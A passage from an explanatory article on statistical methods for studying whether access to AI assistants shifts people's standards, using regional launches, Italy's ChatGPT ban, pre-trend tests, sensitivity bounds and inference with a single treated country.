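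One possibility is that readers' standards rose. If every petition is fluent, fluency may no longer be enough to earn a signature. Corpus and colleagues propose three other explanations, none of which requires readers to have changed their standards:

- The tool may have improved the wording without improving the substance, which matters more to readers.
- Readers may have suspected that AI wrote the petitions and trusted them less, although Change.org did not tell them about the tool.
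- Writers may have felt less attached to petitions they hadn't written themselves, and shared them less.

The last explanation seems especially plausible to me for a site like this one, where most signatures come from people who follow a link from the writer, a friend or the news.

The link between good writing and comments may also have been misleading from the start. Before the tool, people who wrote the text carefully were probably the same people who worked to promote it, and the tool supplies only the text.

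Results from people who wrote two petitions don't establish whether access to the tool made petitions less successful. Among those who gained access between their two petitions, the share with a comment fell from 40.5% to 35.7%, and Corpus and colleagues associate access with worse results. But second petitions also did worse among people whose access hadn't changed, and the odds of a comment fell most among those who had the tool both times. The extra fall among people who gained access, compared with those whose access hadn't changed, is well within the margin of error.

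If readers became stricter, they should also respond less to petitions written without AI. Researchers could test this by showing petitions from 2022 to readers in both countries. But Australians can read American petitions, so their standards might have changed before they had the tool.

### When general assistants reached different countries

Launches of general assistants affect many more kinds of work than a petition tool does. Some regions have waited a long time for them:

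| Tool | Opened first | Opened later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bard (Google) | US and UK, March 2023 | EU and Brazil, 13 July 2023 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | US and UK, 11 July 2023 | EU, 14 May 2024; Canada, 2024 |
| AI Overviews (Google Search) | US, 15 May 2024 | EU, from early 2025 |

Bard's arrival in Europe is less useful as a natural experiment because the comparison countries also got new chatbot features and products that week. *Bard’s latest update* (Krawczyk and Subramanya, 2023), Google's announcement of the launch, also introduced new features for existing users, so the comparison countries got a better Bard on the same day. Two days earlier, Anthropic had opened its Claude 2 chatbot to people in the US and UK, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases upgraded Claude 2 AI chatbot* (2023), so comparing Europeans with Americans that month would compare the effects of one new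 assistant with those of another.

Claude has the longest delay in the table. People in Britain got it ten months before people in Ireland, who share their language and much else. But the Irish already had ChatGPT, and The Decoder notes that people in the EU could reach Claude through a VPN or its API, so the launch probably changed total use of assistants only a little. *OpenAI rival Anthropic launches chatbot Claude in Europe* (Davies, 2024) reports that the launch also came just hours after a new version of ChatGPT, which may have changed people's standards more in one country than in the other. Chatbot Arena was collecting votes at the time, so its log might help researchers study this launch.

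AI Overviews are summaries that Google places above its search results. They appear by default, so users get them whether or not they want them. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared visits from search engines to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to the German versions of the same articles. After the US launch, English traffic fell by 5.45% relative to German and, in a similar comparison, by 4.82% relative to French.

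About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the US. If only Americans had been affected, the fall among them would have been around 14%. That figure is rough because Google was also extending the summaries to other countries in the same months and didn't show them for every search.

People who stop clicking may have become content with a short answer they would once have checked, or they may have found what they needed sooner. Traffic data can't show which explanation is right, but researchers could survey Americans and Germans during the same delay and ask whether a fixed set of short answers was good enough to act on.

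### Why the order of launches isn't random

Regulators cause some of the delays. Google had planned to open Bard in the EU in June 2023, but the Irish data protection regulator objected that it had seen no detailed briefing or assessment of the privacy risks, as Silicon Republic reported. A delay over missing paperwork is useful to researchers because it has little to do with users' standards. But Google changed the product in response, explaining more about its use of data and giving users more control, according to Akin Gump's *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard* (2023). Europeans therefore got a somewhat different Bard, and they got it after a public argument about whether it was safe to use.

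When Anthropic extended Claude to 95 countries later in 2023, it didn't say why it left others out. The Decoder suggested language support, privacy rules or a shortage of computing power as possible reasons. Canada was among the countries left out, and VentureBeat noted that it didn't have Bard either, although it did have ChatGPT. Language and wealth can hardly explain Canada's exclusion, so Canada is a better comparison for the US than most countries where chatbots launched late.

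Expected demand is a more serious problem because it can violate the parallel trends assumption. A company may launch first where interest in AI is growing fastest, and people there may already be trying rival chatbots and becoming harder to please. Market size can cause the same problem if bigger markets also attract more competing products and publicity.

Language affects both when a launch happens and how much it changes. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) analysed 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from 2024. It found that in countries where chatbots handled the local languages poorly, people used English far more than would be expected from those countries' populations. A launch in such a country may mainly reach people with good English, whose standards may differ from everyone else's.

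People also use chatbots for different things in different countries. Daepp and Slaughter found schoolwork more common in poorer countries and leisure more common in richer ones. Someone might become stricter about homework answers and easier to please about film recommendations. If so, the overall effect of a launch would depend on the local mix of uses, so researchers should compare the same kind of task in each country.

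### Countries where ChatGPT is unavailable

Countries where ChatGPT has never officially launched seem an obvious comparison group. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) compares Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, with its Russian version and a similar Chinese site, because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. It also compares Stack Overflow with two mathematics sites, because ChatGPT was bad at mathematics at the time.

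After ChatGPT's release, posts on Stack Overflow fell by about 16% relative to the other sites, and the gap grew to around 25% by the end of April 2023. These comparisons have their own weaknesses, because Russia was at war and China lifted most of its Covid restrictions a week after ChatGPT came out, both of which could have changed how much time programmers spent online.

Stack Overflow's users vote posts up or down, and the average number of votes per post did not change noticeably. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues take this as a sign that ChatGPT replaced good posts as well as poor ones. The steady average does not show that voters' standards stayed the same, because the number of votes also depends on how many people read a post. If there were fewer readers, each must have voted more often to keep the average steady. The researchers also did not compare votes with those on the other sites.

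*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) gives a reason not to generalise from Stack Overflow. It compares Reddit communities whose questions a chatbot can answer directly with other communities, and rules out a fall in posts of more than 3.4%. The large changes in those communities came only after the main study period. A researcher who looked for a change in standards only in the first few months after a launch might also miss a later one.

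People can still use a chatbot in countries where it hasn't officially launched. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, trained a classifier to detect ChatGPT's style in the abstracts of preprints, which are scientific papers posted before review. By August 2023 they detected it in about 12.6% of preprints, and use was 7.7% higher in countries where ChatGPT was prohibited. Most of the preprints from those countries came from China, and the difference appeared before the first major Chinese chatbot opened to the public. Scientists who have to publish in a foreign language have an unusually strong reason to get round a block, so the result may not hold for programmers or the public.

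For scientists, though, the comparison could give an estimate with the wrong sign. Suppose use rises by 20 percentage points in a country where ChatGPT is supported and by 28 in one where it isn't, an exposure gap of −8 points. If using ChatGPT makes people stricter, standards will rise more in the unsupported country, and access will appear to make people more lenient. Researchers therefore need to measure use in both countries rather than infer it from a list of supported countries.

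### When countries gain access on different dates

Launches often come in waves, which creates a problem even if the order is random and nobody uses a VPN. Suppose an assistant makes people stricter the longer they use it, and nothing else changes. It adds 2 percentage points to the share of fixed answers they reject in their first month of access and 8 points by their second.

| | Month 0 | Month 1 | Month 2 |
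| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early region (access from month 1) | 20% | 22% | 28% |
| Late region (access from month 2) | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Region without access | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In month 1, comparing the early region with the late one, which doesn't have the assistant yet, gives the correct estimate of +2. In month 2, the late region gains access and its rejections rise by 2 points. Using the early region as the comparison now means subtracting its own 6-point rise, which gives an estimate of 2 − 6 = −4. The early region is a bad comparison because its users are still changing in response to their own launch.

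The usual regression, with fixed effects for regions and months and a single term for having access, uses both comparisons. With only the early and late regions in the data, it gives the average of the two comparisons, −1, so the assistant appears to have made people more lenient even though every effect in the table is positive. Adding the region without access raises the estimate to +2, half the true average of 4 (the effects are 2, 8 and 2).

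The size of the error depends on how fast the effect grows. If rejections in the early region had risen only to 23% in month 2, comparing the late and early regions would give 2 − 1 = +1, which has the right sign but is too small. If the effect had stayed at 2 points, there would be no error. Standard drift is likely to build up gradually, so studies of it are particularly prone to this error.

The economists Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna developed an estimator that avoids it, which Corpus and colleagues used for their weekly estimates. It calculates a separate effect for each group of regions and each period. $ATT(g,t)$ is the average effect in period $t$ on the group that gained access in period $g$:

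$$ATT(g,t) = E[Y_t(g) - Y_t(0) \mid G = g]$$

$Y_t(g)$ is the group's outcome with access from period $g$, and $Y_t(0)$ is what it would have been without access. Nobody can observe the second of these, so in its simplest form the method estimates the difference as

$$\widehat{ATT}(g,t) = (\bar{Y}_{g,t} - \bar{Y}_{g,g-1}) - (\bar{Y}_{C,t} - \bar{Y}_{C,g-1})$$

where $C$ is a comparison group that still has no access in period $t$. Each group's change runs from the last period before its own launch, and no region serves as a comparison once it has the assistant. With the region without access as $C$, the table gives:

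- early region, month 1: (22 − 20) − (20 − 20) = 2
- early region, month 2: (28 − 20) − (20 − 20) = 8
- late region, month 2: (22 − 20) − (20 − 20) = 2

Researchers can then average these effects to suit their question. The overall average is 4 points. Averaging by length of access makes more sense for drift, and gives 2 points in the first month and 8 in the second.

The method needs a comparison region that is still without the assistant. Without the third region, it could estimate only the early region's effect in month 1, because by month 2 everyone would have the assistant. Corpus and colleagues avoided this problem by ending their main comparison before Australians got the petition tool. Their three other countries had the same official launch date, so they needed to estimate only one effect for each week.

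Averages by length of access can mislead if the regions differ. In the example, the second-month figure comes entirely from the early region. If a company launched first where people were most enthusiastic, those people might react more strongly than people in the late region ever would, and the average would exaggerate how fast standards drift in general. Comparing the two regions after the same length of access is a partial check, and in the example both show an effect of 2 points in their first month.

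## Testing the comparison group, the exposure gap and the uncertainty

An estimate from a ban, an outage or a launch can be wrong because the comparison country was already changing differently, or because most people kept using assistants anyway. Even a sound estimate can have a margin of error that is much too small. Researchers can check for each of these problems, but none of the checks is conclusive.

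### Trends before the event

Researchers can't test parallel trends directly, but they can see whether the two countries were changing alike before the ban. An event study makes this comparison separately for each period. Suppose the researchers in the invented example of a ban had measured rejections every week:

| Share of answers rejected | Week −4 | Week −3 | Week −2 | Week −1 | Ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
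| Country with the ban | 20.5% | 19% | 20.5% | 20% | 17% |
| Comparison country | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 21% |
| Gap in points | +0.5 | −1 | +0.5 | 0 | −4 |

The matching regression has one coefficient for each week except the last one before the ban:

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \phi_t + \sum_{r \neq -1} \beta_r\,(D_i \times 1[t = r]) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

The term $1[t = r]$ equals 1 in week $r$ and 0 otherwise, so $\beta_r$ is the gap between the countries in week $r$ minus the gap in week −1. Researchers plot these coefficients with their confidence intervals. The coefficients for the weeks before the ban should be close to zero, and a steady slope in them suggests that the countries were already diverging.

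For staggered launches, Roth (2024), in *Interpreting Event-Studies from Recent Difference-in-Differences Methods*, warns against reading plots from the newer estimators in the same way as conventional ones. Some of these estimators compare each period before the launch with the one just before it, but each later period with the last one before the launch. A steady divergence between the groups can then look like a sudden change at the launch.

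Several of the ban, outage and launch studies used placebo dates as a similar check. In the table, a pretend ban in week −1 gives an estimate of −0.5 points, which is small compared with the real estimate of −4. A placebo estimate about as large as the real one would cast doubt on the real one.

Researchers can also look at an outcome that the event should not affect. For example, the same panel could judge photographs of hotel rooms, which have little to do with chatbots. If people in the country with the ban also became more lenient about hotel rooms, something other than the ban probably changed their mood or patience that week. Choosing such an outcome is difficult because long use of assistants might make people stricter about everything.

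### Why passing the test is weak evidence

Researchers usually count a pre-trend test as passed if none of the coefficients before the event is statistically significant. That can happen because the countries were changing alike, or because the data were too noisy to reveal a difference. Bonabi and colleagues' study of Italy's ban passes. But given its standard errors, output in Italy would have had to differ by 7–9% in any one week before the ban, relative to the last week before it, to count as significant. They report an effect of 6.4%, so the test could easily have missed a divergence of that size before the ban.

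*Pre-test with Caution* (Roth, 2022) gives a simple example of how drift can be mistaken for an effect. Suppose an event has no effect, but two countries are drifting apart at a steady rate, and there is one measurement before the baseline and one after it. The drift produces a gap of the same size on either side of the baseline. If a test for earlier drift detects it half the time, the drift will also produce a "significant" effect half the time, instead of the intended 5%.

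Roth took 12 published economics papers and simulated a steady drift that their tests would have detected half the time. In the worst case, the error from the drift was larger than the effect the paper reported, and a 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time.

Keeping only the studies that pass the test can make the error worse. Suppose the affected country's figures are drifting upwards, but the figure for the last week before the event happens to be low. The earlier weeks then look level with that week, so the study passes the test, and the weeks after the event look even higher than they would against a typical week. In most of the papers Roth examined, the bias was larger among the simulated datasets that passed the test than among all the simulated datasets.

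Testing for pre-trends is still better than not testing. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) simulated two groups that drifted apart by a tenth of a standard deviation per period, with an event that had no effect. A standard analysis found an effect in 72% of all cases and in 25% of those that passed a pre-trend test. The test removed many of the bad comparisons, but those that passed still gave false positives five times as often as they should.

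Two groups can follow perfectly parallel trends until the event and then diverge for an unrelated reason. Roth and colleagues repeat an example from the economists Ariella Kahn-Lang and Kevin Lang. Boys and girls grow at the same average rate until about the age of 13 and then diverge, but it would be wrong to conclude that bar mitzvahs, which boys have at 13, make them taller. With chatbots, a rival assistant might launch in one country during the week of a ban, and earlier data would not reveal it.

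One improvement is to assume that the earlier divergence was large unless the data show it was small, as in the tests Roth and colleagues describe. In the invented example, researchers might demand good evidence that no weekly gap before the ban exceeded 2 points. A study with a few noisy weeks of data would rightly fail this test.

### How far the trends would have to diverge

Passing or failing matters less than how much divergence it would take to explain the result. The economists Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth developed a way to calculate this. Let $\delta_r$ be the change in the gap between the countries from one week to the next before the ban, and let $\delta_1$ be the change that would have happened in the first week of the ban without it. Their method assumes that

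$$|\delta_1| \leq M \times \max_{r<0} |\delta_r|.$$

The hidden divergence is at most $M$ times the largest one seen before the ban. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) notes that $M = 0$ is the assumption of parallel trends. In the invented data, the largest weekly change in the gap before the ban is 1.5 points.

| $M$ | Divergence allowed | Effect of the ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 1 | 1.5 points | −5.5 to −2.5 |
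| 2 | 3 points | −7 to −1 |
| 2.67 | 4 points | −8 to 0 |

The conclusion that the ban made people more lenient holds until $M$ reaches 2.67, the breakdown value, which Roth and colleagues recommend reporting routinely. The full method also widens each range to account for sampling error, including uncertainty about the earlier changes.

The weekly figures in Bonabi and colleagues' study allow a rough version of this check for Italy. The largest week-to-week change before the ban was about 5%, and output in the first week of the ban was 7.9% lower than in the week before. With $M = 1$, the effect in that first week lies between −12.5% and −3%. Adding the ordinary margin of error widens the range to between −18% and +4%, so the effect could be zero.

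The average over the whole ban is more fragile, because the countries could drift a little further apart each week. An $M$ of about 0.4 would be enough to explain that average, even without allowing for sampling error. This standard is harsh, since much of the 5% is probably noise.

If the gap was moving steadily in one direction, it makes more sense to assume it would have kept moving that way. Rambachan and Roth have a second version of their method for this case. In that version, according to *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026), $M = 0$ means that the earlier trend continues in a straight line, and larger values allow it to bend.

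In Italy, output was already falling relative to the comparison countries before the ban. A straight line through the eight weekly figures before the ban, continued through it, would put output an average of 4.5% below the last week before the ban. The actual figure was 4.8%, so the earlier trend accounts for nearly all of the fall. But the same line would put output 7–10% down in the four weeks after ChatGPT returned, when it was actually back to about its earlier level. The recovery is therefore better evidence than the fall that the ban reduced output.

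### The days before Easter

Kreitmeir and Raschky compared four ordinary weekdays with the four weekdays before Good Friday. For less experienced programmers, a joint test found no significant differences between Italy and the other countries before the ban. But ordinary weekdays can't show how Italians and their neighbours change their work as Easter approaches. Maundy Thursday, the last day of the comparison, is a public holiday in most of Spain. The main result holds when Spanish users are excluded, but less obvious habits could also differ, such as when people start their holidays or try to finish a project.

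A bound based on the earlier days would understate the uncertainty here. *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) warns that multiplying earlier differences by $M$ gives too narrow a range when those differences are small but uninformative. It suggests that researchers set the largest plausible divergence themselves.

A reasonable value for the divergence is 1.6 points, the "effect" that the same comparison gave for newer users in the week before Easter 2022. The estimate during the ban was 1.9 points. Allowing for that divergence in either direction gives a range of 0.3 to 3.5 points, and adding the margin of error widens it to roughly −1.8 to +5.6.

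The 2022 result is too imprecise to be reassuring, although Kreitmeir and Raschky find it so because it isn't statistically significant. Its 95% interval runs from −1.8 to +5.0 points, which includes the estimate for the ban. GitHub's public records go back to 2011, so researchers could repeat the comparison for many Easters. *Beyond Pretrends* proposes a version of the bound that gives some earlier periods more weight than others. Here, previous Easters should clearly get more weight than an ordinary week in March.

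Bonabi and colleagues have a longer baseline and control for the number of working days. In their model, an extra working day raises a week's output by 6.9%. One mistake in a country's holiday calendar could therefore change the estimate for a week by about as much as the effect they report for the ban.

### From access to use

A small estimate of the access effect may mean that assistants hardly change anyone's standards, or that the event hardly changed anyone's use. Dividing the estimate by the exposure gap, as in the first example of a ban, helps to distinguish these explanations. Suppose 20% of people in a country use a chatbot and half of them get round a ban on it. If use in the comparison country stays the same, the exposure gap is 10 percentage points. An access effect of only 0.5 points then implies an effect of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 points among the people who stopped using the chatbot.

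Dividing by the exposure gap also magnifies errors in the access effect. With a gap of 10 points, a bias of 0.2 points in the access effect becomes a bias of 2 points in the result, and the margin of error also grows tenfold. The gap may be uncertain too. If researchers know only that between a third and two thirds of users got round the ban, the effect could be anything from 3.75 to 7.5 points. To measure the gap, they need to ask people in both countries how much they used assistants before and during the ban. Searches for VPNs, the best evidence from Italy, can't measure it. If the measured gap could plausibly be zero, researchers shouldn't divide by it.

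A 2024 field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, shows the difference between access and use. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,940 recently hired customer service workers on Taobao, the company's shopping site. Alibaba gave 2,895 of them, chosen at random, an assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. Workers could send, edit or ignore its suggestions. Over four weeks, 17.9% of those with access never used the assistant and 6.2% used it in every chat.

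| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of use in every chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to identify the problem | −8.2% | −32.3% |
| Length of the chat | −1.1% | −4.2% |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | +0.042 | +0.184 |
| Share of dissatisfied customers | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Share returning with the same problem within three days | no clear effect | no clear effect |

The ratings imply an exposure gap of 0.042 / 0.184, or about 23%. The gap depends on how one counts use. The average worker used the assistant in 28.7% of chats on a given day, but workers used it in 21.5% of all chats. Dividing 0.042 by the first figure gives an effect of 0.15 points, and dividing it by the second gives 0.20. Researchers running a survey about a ban would face the same choice, because they could count people, days or questions.

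Alibaba's experiment is useful here because the workers didn't choose who had access, and only those with access could use the assistant. The main condition left to check is that access affects the outcome only through use. With a ban, the publicity might make some people curious enough to start using a chatbot, which would break a condition for dividing by the exposure gap. The Alibaba experiment doesn't measure anyone's standards, however. Customers were more satisfied although their problems were no more likely to stay solved, perhaps because the conversation went better.

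Ni and colleagues test the condition on workers who had the assistant but never used it, and find no significant effects on them. This result supports the condition, though workers who ignore a new tool for a month may be unusual.

The equivalent check for a ban is to measure the standards of people who never used chatbots. They lose nothing when a ban begins, so their standards shouldn't change. Suppose their standards do change by 0.3 points because news of the ban made everyone think differently about AI. If users changed by 0.3 points for the same reason, only 0.2 of the 0.5-point access effect came from losing the chatbot. The estimated effect on those who stopped then falls from 5 points to 2.

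The result applies only to people whose use the event changed, and others may react differently. Ni and colleagues split workers by their previous ratings and found that access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points in the lowest fifth and lowered them by 0.28 in the highest. The lowest fifth also used the assistant about twice as much. So an estimate based on people who readily adopt a tool could have the wrong sign for those who don't.

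Some of this contrast may be regression to the mean, since workers with unusually bad ratings one month tend to do better the next month anyway. Comparing them with similar workers without access would remove this, but it is unclear whether the model makes that comparison. If the five groups had equal weight and the one effect that Ni and colleagues describe only as insignificant were near zero, the average effect would be about 0.16, much larger than the overall effect of 0.042.

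### When the comparison group is affected too

Many programmers in the comparison countries worked with Italians during the ban. Of the 36,358 users in Kreitmeir and Raschky's study, 11,938 appear in their separate analysis of projects with users from both Italy and a comparison country. That analysis covers the people most likely to affect each other.

These spillovers can make an effect look too large or too small. If an Italian programmer without ChatGPT makes one fewer change a day and a French colleague makes one more to compensate, the difference-in-differences estimate is −2, though the Italian made only one fewer change. With standards, the colleague is more likely to shift in the same direction as the Italian, which hides part of the effect.

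People can also be affected by AI text without using AI. At Alibaba, customers had no access to the assistant, but those whose worker used it wrote shorter and simpler messages, sent fewer pictures and replied more often with a brief confirmation. Their messages were still shorter later in the chat, after the assistant had stopped making suggestions. They may just have had fewer questions to answer, so this is weak evidence about their standards.

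A chatbot ban complicates a study of standards because it can change what people read in both countries. Readers in the comparison country may receive fewer AI-written emails from the country with the ban and get used to a different quality of writing. In the country with the ban, people who never used a chatbot also read less AI text. If their standards change as a result, the access effect includes that change, and dividing by the exposure gap wrongly attributes it to the people who stopped using chatbots.

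Researchers can look for spillovers by recording, before the event, how much each person works with people in the other country. Suppose a third of the comparison group has close Italian colleagues, and those people reject 1.5 points fewer answers during the ban than the rest of the group. They lower the group's average rejection rate by 0.5 points, so an estimated effect of −4 points should have been −4.5. If only people with such contacts change how often they reject answers when the ban begins, the others make a better comparison group. Finding non-users who read no AI text is much harder and may no longer be possible in many jobs.

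### One banned country

With tens of thousands of programmers, the studies of Italy's ban appear to have plenty of data. For some purposes, though, they have a single observation, because only one country lost ChatGPT. Adapting the notation of Roth and colleagues, the estimate from any such study consists of three parts:

$$\hat\beta = \beta + (\Delta\nu_1 - \overline{\Delta\nu}_0) + (\overline{\Delta\varepsilon}_1 - \overline{\Delta\varepsilon}_0)$$

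$\beta$ is the true effect. $\Delta\nu_1$ is the change in the banned country caused by anything besides the ban that affected the whole country, such as a strike or a heat wave, and $\overline{\Delta\nu}_0$ is the average of such changes in the comparison countries. The last bracket contains the differences between individuals, which average out as more people take part, but the national changes remain.

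The studies of the ban cluster their standard errors by user, which accounts only for correlation between the same person's figures on different days, so the standard errors leave out these national changes.

Suppose researchers survey 10,000 people in each of two countries. Changes in strictness have a standard deviation of 30 points across individuals and 1 point across countries. Clustering by user ignores the national changes and gives a standard error of 0.42, when the true standard error is about 1.48. An estimate of −2 would therefore appear to be nearly five standard errors from zero when it is really only 1.4. With a million people in each country, the standard error clustered by user would fall to 0.04, but the true standard error would still be 1.41.

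Clustering by country instead makes the problem worse when only one country has the ban. The regression fits that country's change exactly, so the standard error leaves out the country's random variation. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated one affected unit and 100 unaffected ones with no true effect. A test that should have given a false positive 5% of the time gave one 84% of the time. With five affected units, the rate was still 15%. They advise researchers not to report these standard errors when only one unit is affected.

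A simple alternative is a permutation test, which treats each country in turn as if it had the ban, estimates the "effect" each time, and ranks Italy's estimate among the results. If Italy has the largest change of four countries, the p-value is 1/4, or 0.25. It can't be lower, however large Italy's change is, because one of the four countries always ranks first. With all 27 members of the European Union, the smallest possible p-value is 1/27, or 0.037. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 20 countries.

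The test assumes that the ban was equally likely in each of the countries, which is doubtful when a national regulator decides. Differences in sample size are also a problem. An average from a few hundred people in Malta varies far more than one from thousands in Italy, so Malta could easily have the largest change by chance. Dividing each country's estimate by its usual variation reduces this problem.

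The economists Timothy Conley and Christopher Taber proposed using the unaffected countries to estimate how much a country typically changes without a ban. Their method doesn't assume that these changes follow a bell curve, but it needs many comparison countries and assumes that the country with the ban has the same kind of random changes as the others. A later extension by Bruno Ferman and Cristine Pinto allows for countries of different sizes.

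Lau and Li (2025), in *Cluster-robust inference with a single treated cluster using the t-test*, need only two comparison countries. Researchers divide the estimated effect by the standard deviation of the changes in the $m$ comparison countries. In the simplest case, the result is significant if it exceeds

$$\sqrt{\rho^2 + \tfrac{1}{m}} \times t_{m-1}$$

where $t_{m-1}$ is the usual critical value of the t-distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom. Researchers choose $\rho$, the most by which the banned country's random variation could exceed that of any comparison country.

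In the invented example, rejections fell by 3 points in the banned country. Suppose three comparison countries had changes of 0, +1 and +2 points. Their average and standard deviation are both 1, so the ratio is 4 in size. If the banned country is no more variable than the others ($\rho = 1$), the threshold is 4.97 and the result isn't significant. With 26 comparison countries and the same average and spread, the threshold falls to 2.10 and the result is clearly significant. But if the banned country could be twice as variable as those 26, the threshold is at least 4.14 and the result falls just short of significance.

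Unlike a permutation test, the formula can give a small p-value with three comparison countries, because it makes stronger assumptions. The changes in different countries must be independent, and their random parts must be roughly normally distributed. Averages over many people usually are, but a strike affects everyone at once, and three countries are too few to check the distribution of such shocks. A rearrangement test by Andreas Hagemann relies on a similar limit on how much countries differ. Lau and Li note that this test may need at least 14 comparison countries if the country with the ban could be twice as variable as nearly all the others.

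Researchers can also compare the change during a ban with changes in the same country at other times. If the change during a two-week ban is larger than the change in each of 50 ordinary fortnights, it ranks first of 51, which gives a p-value of about 0.02. Alvarez and colleagues explain that such methods need many unaffected periods and assume that random variation is similar throughout. A study that begins measuring standards only a month before a ban has too few earlier periods for this comparison.

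A synthetic control, which is a comparison country built from a weighted average of others, can match the earlier trends better, but it needs a long record. Kreitmeir and Raschky used one for VPN searches with about three weeks of daily figures from before the ban. *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit* (2026) handles a poor match by setting a limit on how far the banned country and its synthetic control could diverge, and widening the interval accordingly. No weighting can remove a shock that happens only in the banned country, because no other country's data contain it.

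Clustering by user can still be defended. Roth and colleagues illustrate this with a comparison of employment in New Jersey and Pennsylvania after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. If researchers treat the two states as random draws from many possible states, two are far too few. They can instead ask only about these two states in those months and count any other difference between them as a violation of parallel trends. The standard errors then need to cover only the variation between individuals, and a separate bound covers the national shocks.

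Researchers who take this second view must set the bound. Suppose they estimate −4 with a standard error of 0.42, clustered by user, and think that national events could have moved the countries apart by up to 2 points. The effect then lies between about −6.8 and −1.2. The studies of Italy's ban report standard errors of this kind but don't bound the effect of national events.

A second country with the same ban would help more than another million users. There are 351 ways to choose two countries out of 27, so the smallest possible p-value in a permutation test would drop from 0.037 to about 0.003. This assumes that the two countries imposed their bans independently, which would be hard to believe if both regulators were reacting to the same data leak.

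## How quickly standards could change, and what else lost access changes

Even if researchers have good comparison countries and find that people under a chatbot ban begin to accept worse work, the reason may be unclear. People's standards may have fallen gradually because they no longer see the assistant's work every day. But they may also accept worse work because improving it has become tedious, or because they are annoyed and want to finish. Timing helps to separate these explanations, since people can get annoyed within minutes, while a gradual fall in standards probably takes weeks or months.

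### A model of gradual adaptation

Chen and colleagues use the psychologist Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory to explain why Chatbot Arena's voters became harsher. In this theory, people judge things against a reference level formed from everything similar they have experienced. When their experience improves, the level rises, and something that hasn't changed looks worse than it used to.

The simplest version for standards is

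$$r(t+1) = r(t) + k\,\big(q(t) - r(t)\big)$$

Here $r(t)$ is a person's standard in week $t$, $q(t)$ is the average quality of the work they have recently seen, and $k$ is the share of the gap between the two that closes each week. Researchers who study organisations use the same kind of equation. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021) applies it to managers who take the first option that meets their "aspiration level", which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. In that model the level follows recent changes in performance, so after enough declines managers will accept another one.

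Suppose someone's standard has settled at the quality they usually get, and that quality then changes by 20 points out of 100. The table shows how far the standard moves for three values of $k$. All inputs are illustrative.

| Share of the gap closed each week | One day | Four weeks (Italy's ban) | Eleven weeks (Change.org's delay) | Ten months (Claude's delay in Ireland) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
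| 1% | 0.03 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 7.0 |
| 5% | 0.15 | 3.7 | 8.6 | 17.8 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 11.8 | 18.3 | 20.0 |

In this model, people end up rejecting about half of what they see, because their standard settles at the average. A standard that settles a fixed distance below the average would be more realistic and would give the same figures in the table.

A single good answer barely raises a reader's standard. If someone reads a hundred answers a week and one is 20 points better than usual, their standard rises by only 0.01 points at $k$ = 5%. This would explain why Arena's voters were no harsher just after seeing a strong model.

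The table is in points of quality, and the effect on rejections depends on which answers people judge. A 3.7-point fall in a person's standard changes nearly a fifth of verdicts if the answers are spread evenly over the 20 points around that standard, but none if every answer is either excellent or terrible.

### How fast users changed in longer studies

Nobody has measured $k$ for users' standards, but several studies have followed chatbot users for days or months. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity so that it sounded warm and eager for a relationship with some participants and cold and formal with others. After the first session, participants rated the warm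 versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points.

Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session, and ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. Adaptation can explain both changes if people started with expectations between the two, whereas boredom could explain only the fall. In the model, the difference between the groups shrinks by the share $k$ each session, so going from 11 to 4 points implies a $k$ of about 5% per session, or 23% a week. That is more than four times the middle value in the table. But finding a chatbot engaging isn't the same as finding its work acceptable, and participants who used only one version may have gradually spread their ratings over the whole scale.

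The warm versions' lead in helpfulness didn't change over the month, so Kirk and colleagues conclude that people get used to a chatbot's charm but don't change their view of its usefulness. This may be too strong. Participants found the warm and cold versions almost equally helpful on average, so they had little difference in quality to get used to, and the adaptation model wouldn't predict a change either. Helpfulness ratings also fell by 0.28 points a session among people who discussed emotional topics, compared with people who discussed politics.

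Ibrahim and colleagues have the most direct evidence on standards for other people. After twelve conversations over three weeks, users of a flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of a neutral one. The flattered group spent no less time with others. In a separate experiment by the same team, a flattering conversation about a conflict didn't make people blame the other person more.

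These results make it more plausible that chatbot users come to hold friends and family to a higher standard, but the evidence is still limited. The difference is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues planned the measure only as exploratory. Both groups used a chatbot, so the comparison isolates the effect of flattery rather than of chatbot use itself. No one in the study judged the same human conversation before and after using the chatbot.

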